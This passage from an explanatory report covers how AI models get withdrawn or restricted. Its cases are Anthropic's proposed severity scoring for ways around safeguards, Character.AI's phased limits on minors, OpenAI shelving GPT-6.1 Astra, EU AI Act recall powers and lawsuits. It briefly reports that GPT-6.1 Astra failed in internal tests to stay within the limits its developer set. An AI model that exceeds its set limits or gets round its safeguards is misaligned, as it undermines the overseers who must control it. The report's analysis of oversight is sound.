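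Anthropic also proposed scoring each newly discovered way around a model's safeguards. The score would reflect how much dangerous ability the technique unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and to use. For the most severe class, Anthropic says it will begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. Setting this rule in advance could make urgent decisions less vulnerable to pressure, because the company would not have to argue about its threshold while customers were complaining. However, the countermeasures need not include withdrawing the model.

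Bove (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had other reasons to improve its relations with the government. It had filed for a stock market listing, and investors would worry about a company whose models officials could switch off at any time.

### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI is a harder test because it sells conversations with invented characters, and many of its users were attached to them. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18, but not for adults, by 25 November. Until then it would limit minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day and gradually lower that limit.

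At the time, the company faced a lawsuit that Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, had filed after her 14-year-old son's suicide. According to Mondaq, a federal court had allowed her claims about the app's design to proceed that May. The parties later settled before the court ruled on the merits. Garcia's case probably made the expected cost of harm to minors much larger than the value of their subscriptions.

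Character.AI apologised to its teenage users when it removed a feature from minors, but it does not appear to have reversed the decision. Replika's maker took erotic roleplay away from paying adults and restored it to existing users after seven weeks of protest. The companies depended equally on users' attachment, but Character.AI could keep its adult customers because its change affected only minors.

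The 27 days between announcement and deadline delayed the removal of something the company considered unsafe for minors. There was a case for the delay, because suddenly cutting off a teenager who relies on a companion could itself be dangerous. The fastest withdrawal therefore isn't always the safest for attached users. A falling daily limit is a reasonable compromise, since it reduces exposure immediately and gives people time to adjust.

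### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

Withdrawing a model is easiest before release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within the limits OpenAI had set in internal tests. OpenAI gave up revenue and time, but it had no users to placate because the public had never used the model.

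This case supports the calculation only weakly. Backlash was close to zero, so the case can't show how OpenAI would have weighed a serious fault against millions of angry customers. It does suggest that a company worried about users' attachment to its models should find as many faults as it can before release.

Some faults will appear only in use, and a limited release can limit how many people are attached to the model when those faults are found. Bove reports that Anthropic offered the Mythos models to a selected group earlier in 2026, before releasing Fable 5 with more safeguards to the public. But a few hundred expert users may not reveal the faults that matter most to lonely or distressed people, who use the model for different things.

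### When a regulator decides

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 93 lets it request that a developer restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

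On revenue of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, more than twice the highest estimate above ($278 million) of what OpenAI could have lost in a year if GPT-4o's remaining subscribers had left. Customers cannot override such a request. They could make compliance more expensive by cancelling, but the developer would normally lose more by keeping the model in service.

The procedure is probably slower than the American order against Fable 5. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and can accept binding commitments to reduce the risk instead of removing the model. Developers can challenge its decisions in EU courts. The power also came too late for GPT-4o in ChatGPT, because the Act gives developers until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

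Courts may become another route to withdrawing a model. In June 2026 Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI, and Black Enterprise cites a Reuters report of suits by eight states. Private plaintiffs have also asked for more than money. Gordon's mother wants a court to order better safeguards, and Nelson's parents asked for a pause in the release of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions. A developer would have to obey such an order whatever its users wanted.

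A decision to withdraw a model can still be wrong when customers have no say in it. If Anthropic was right about Fable 5, the government cut off hundreds of millions of people over a minor weakness, despite the company's objections. Officials also answer to voters and listen to large companies, so organised users could try to persuade a regulator instead of the developer. If a developer has published a model's weights, the Commission can stop the developer from distributing more copies in the EU but can't recall the ones people already have.
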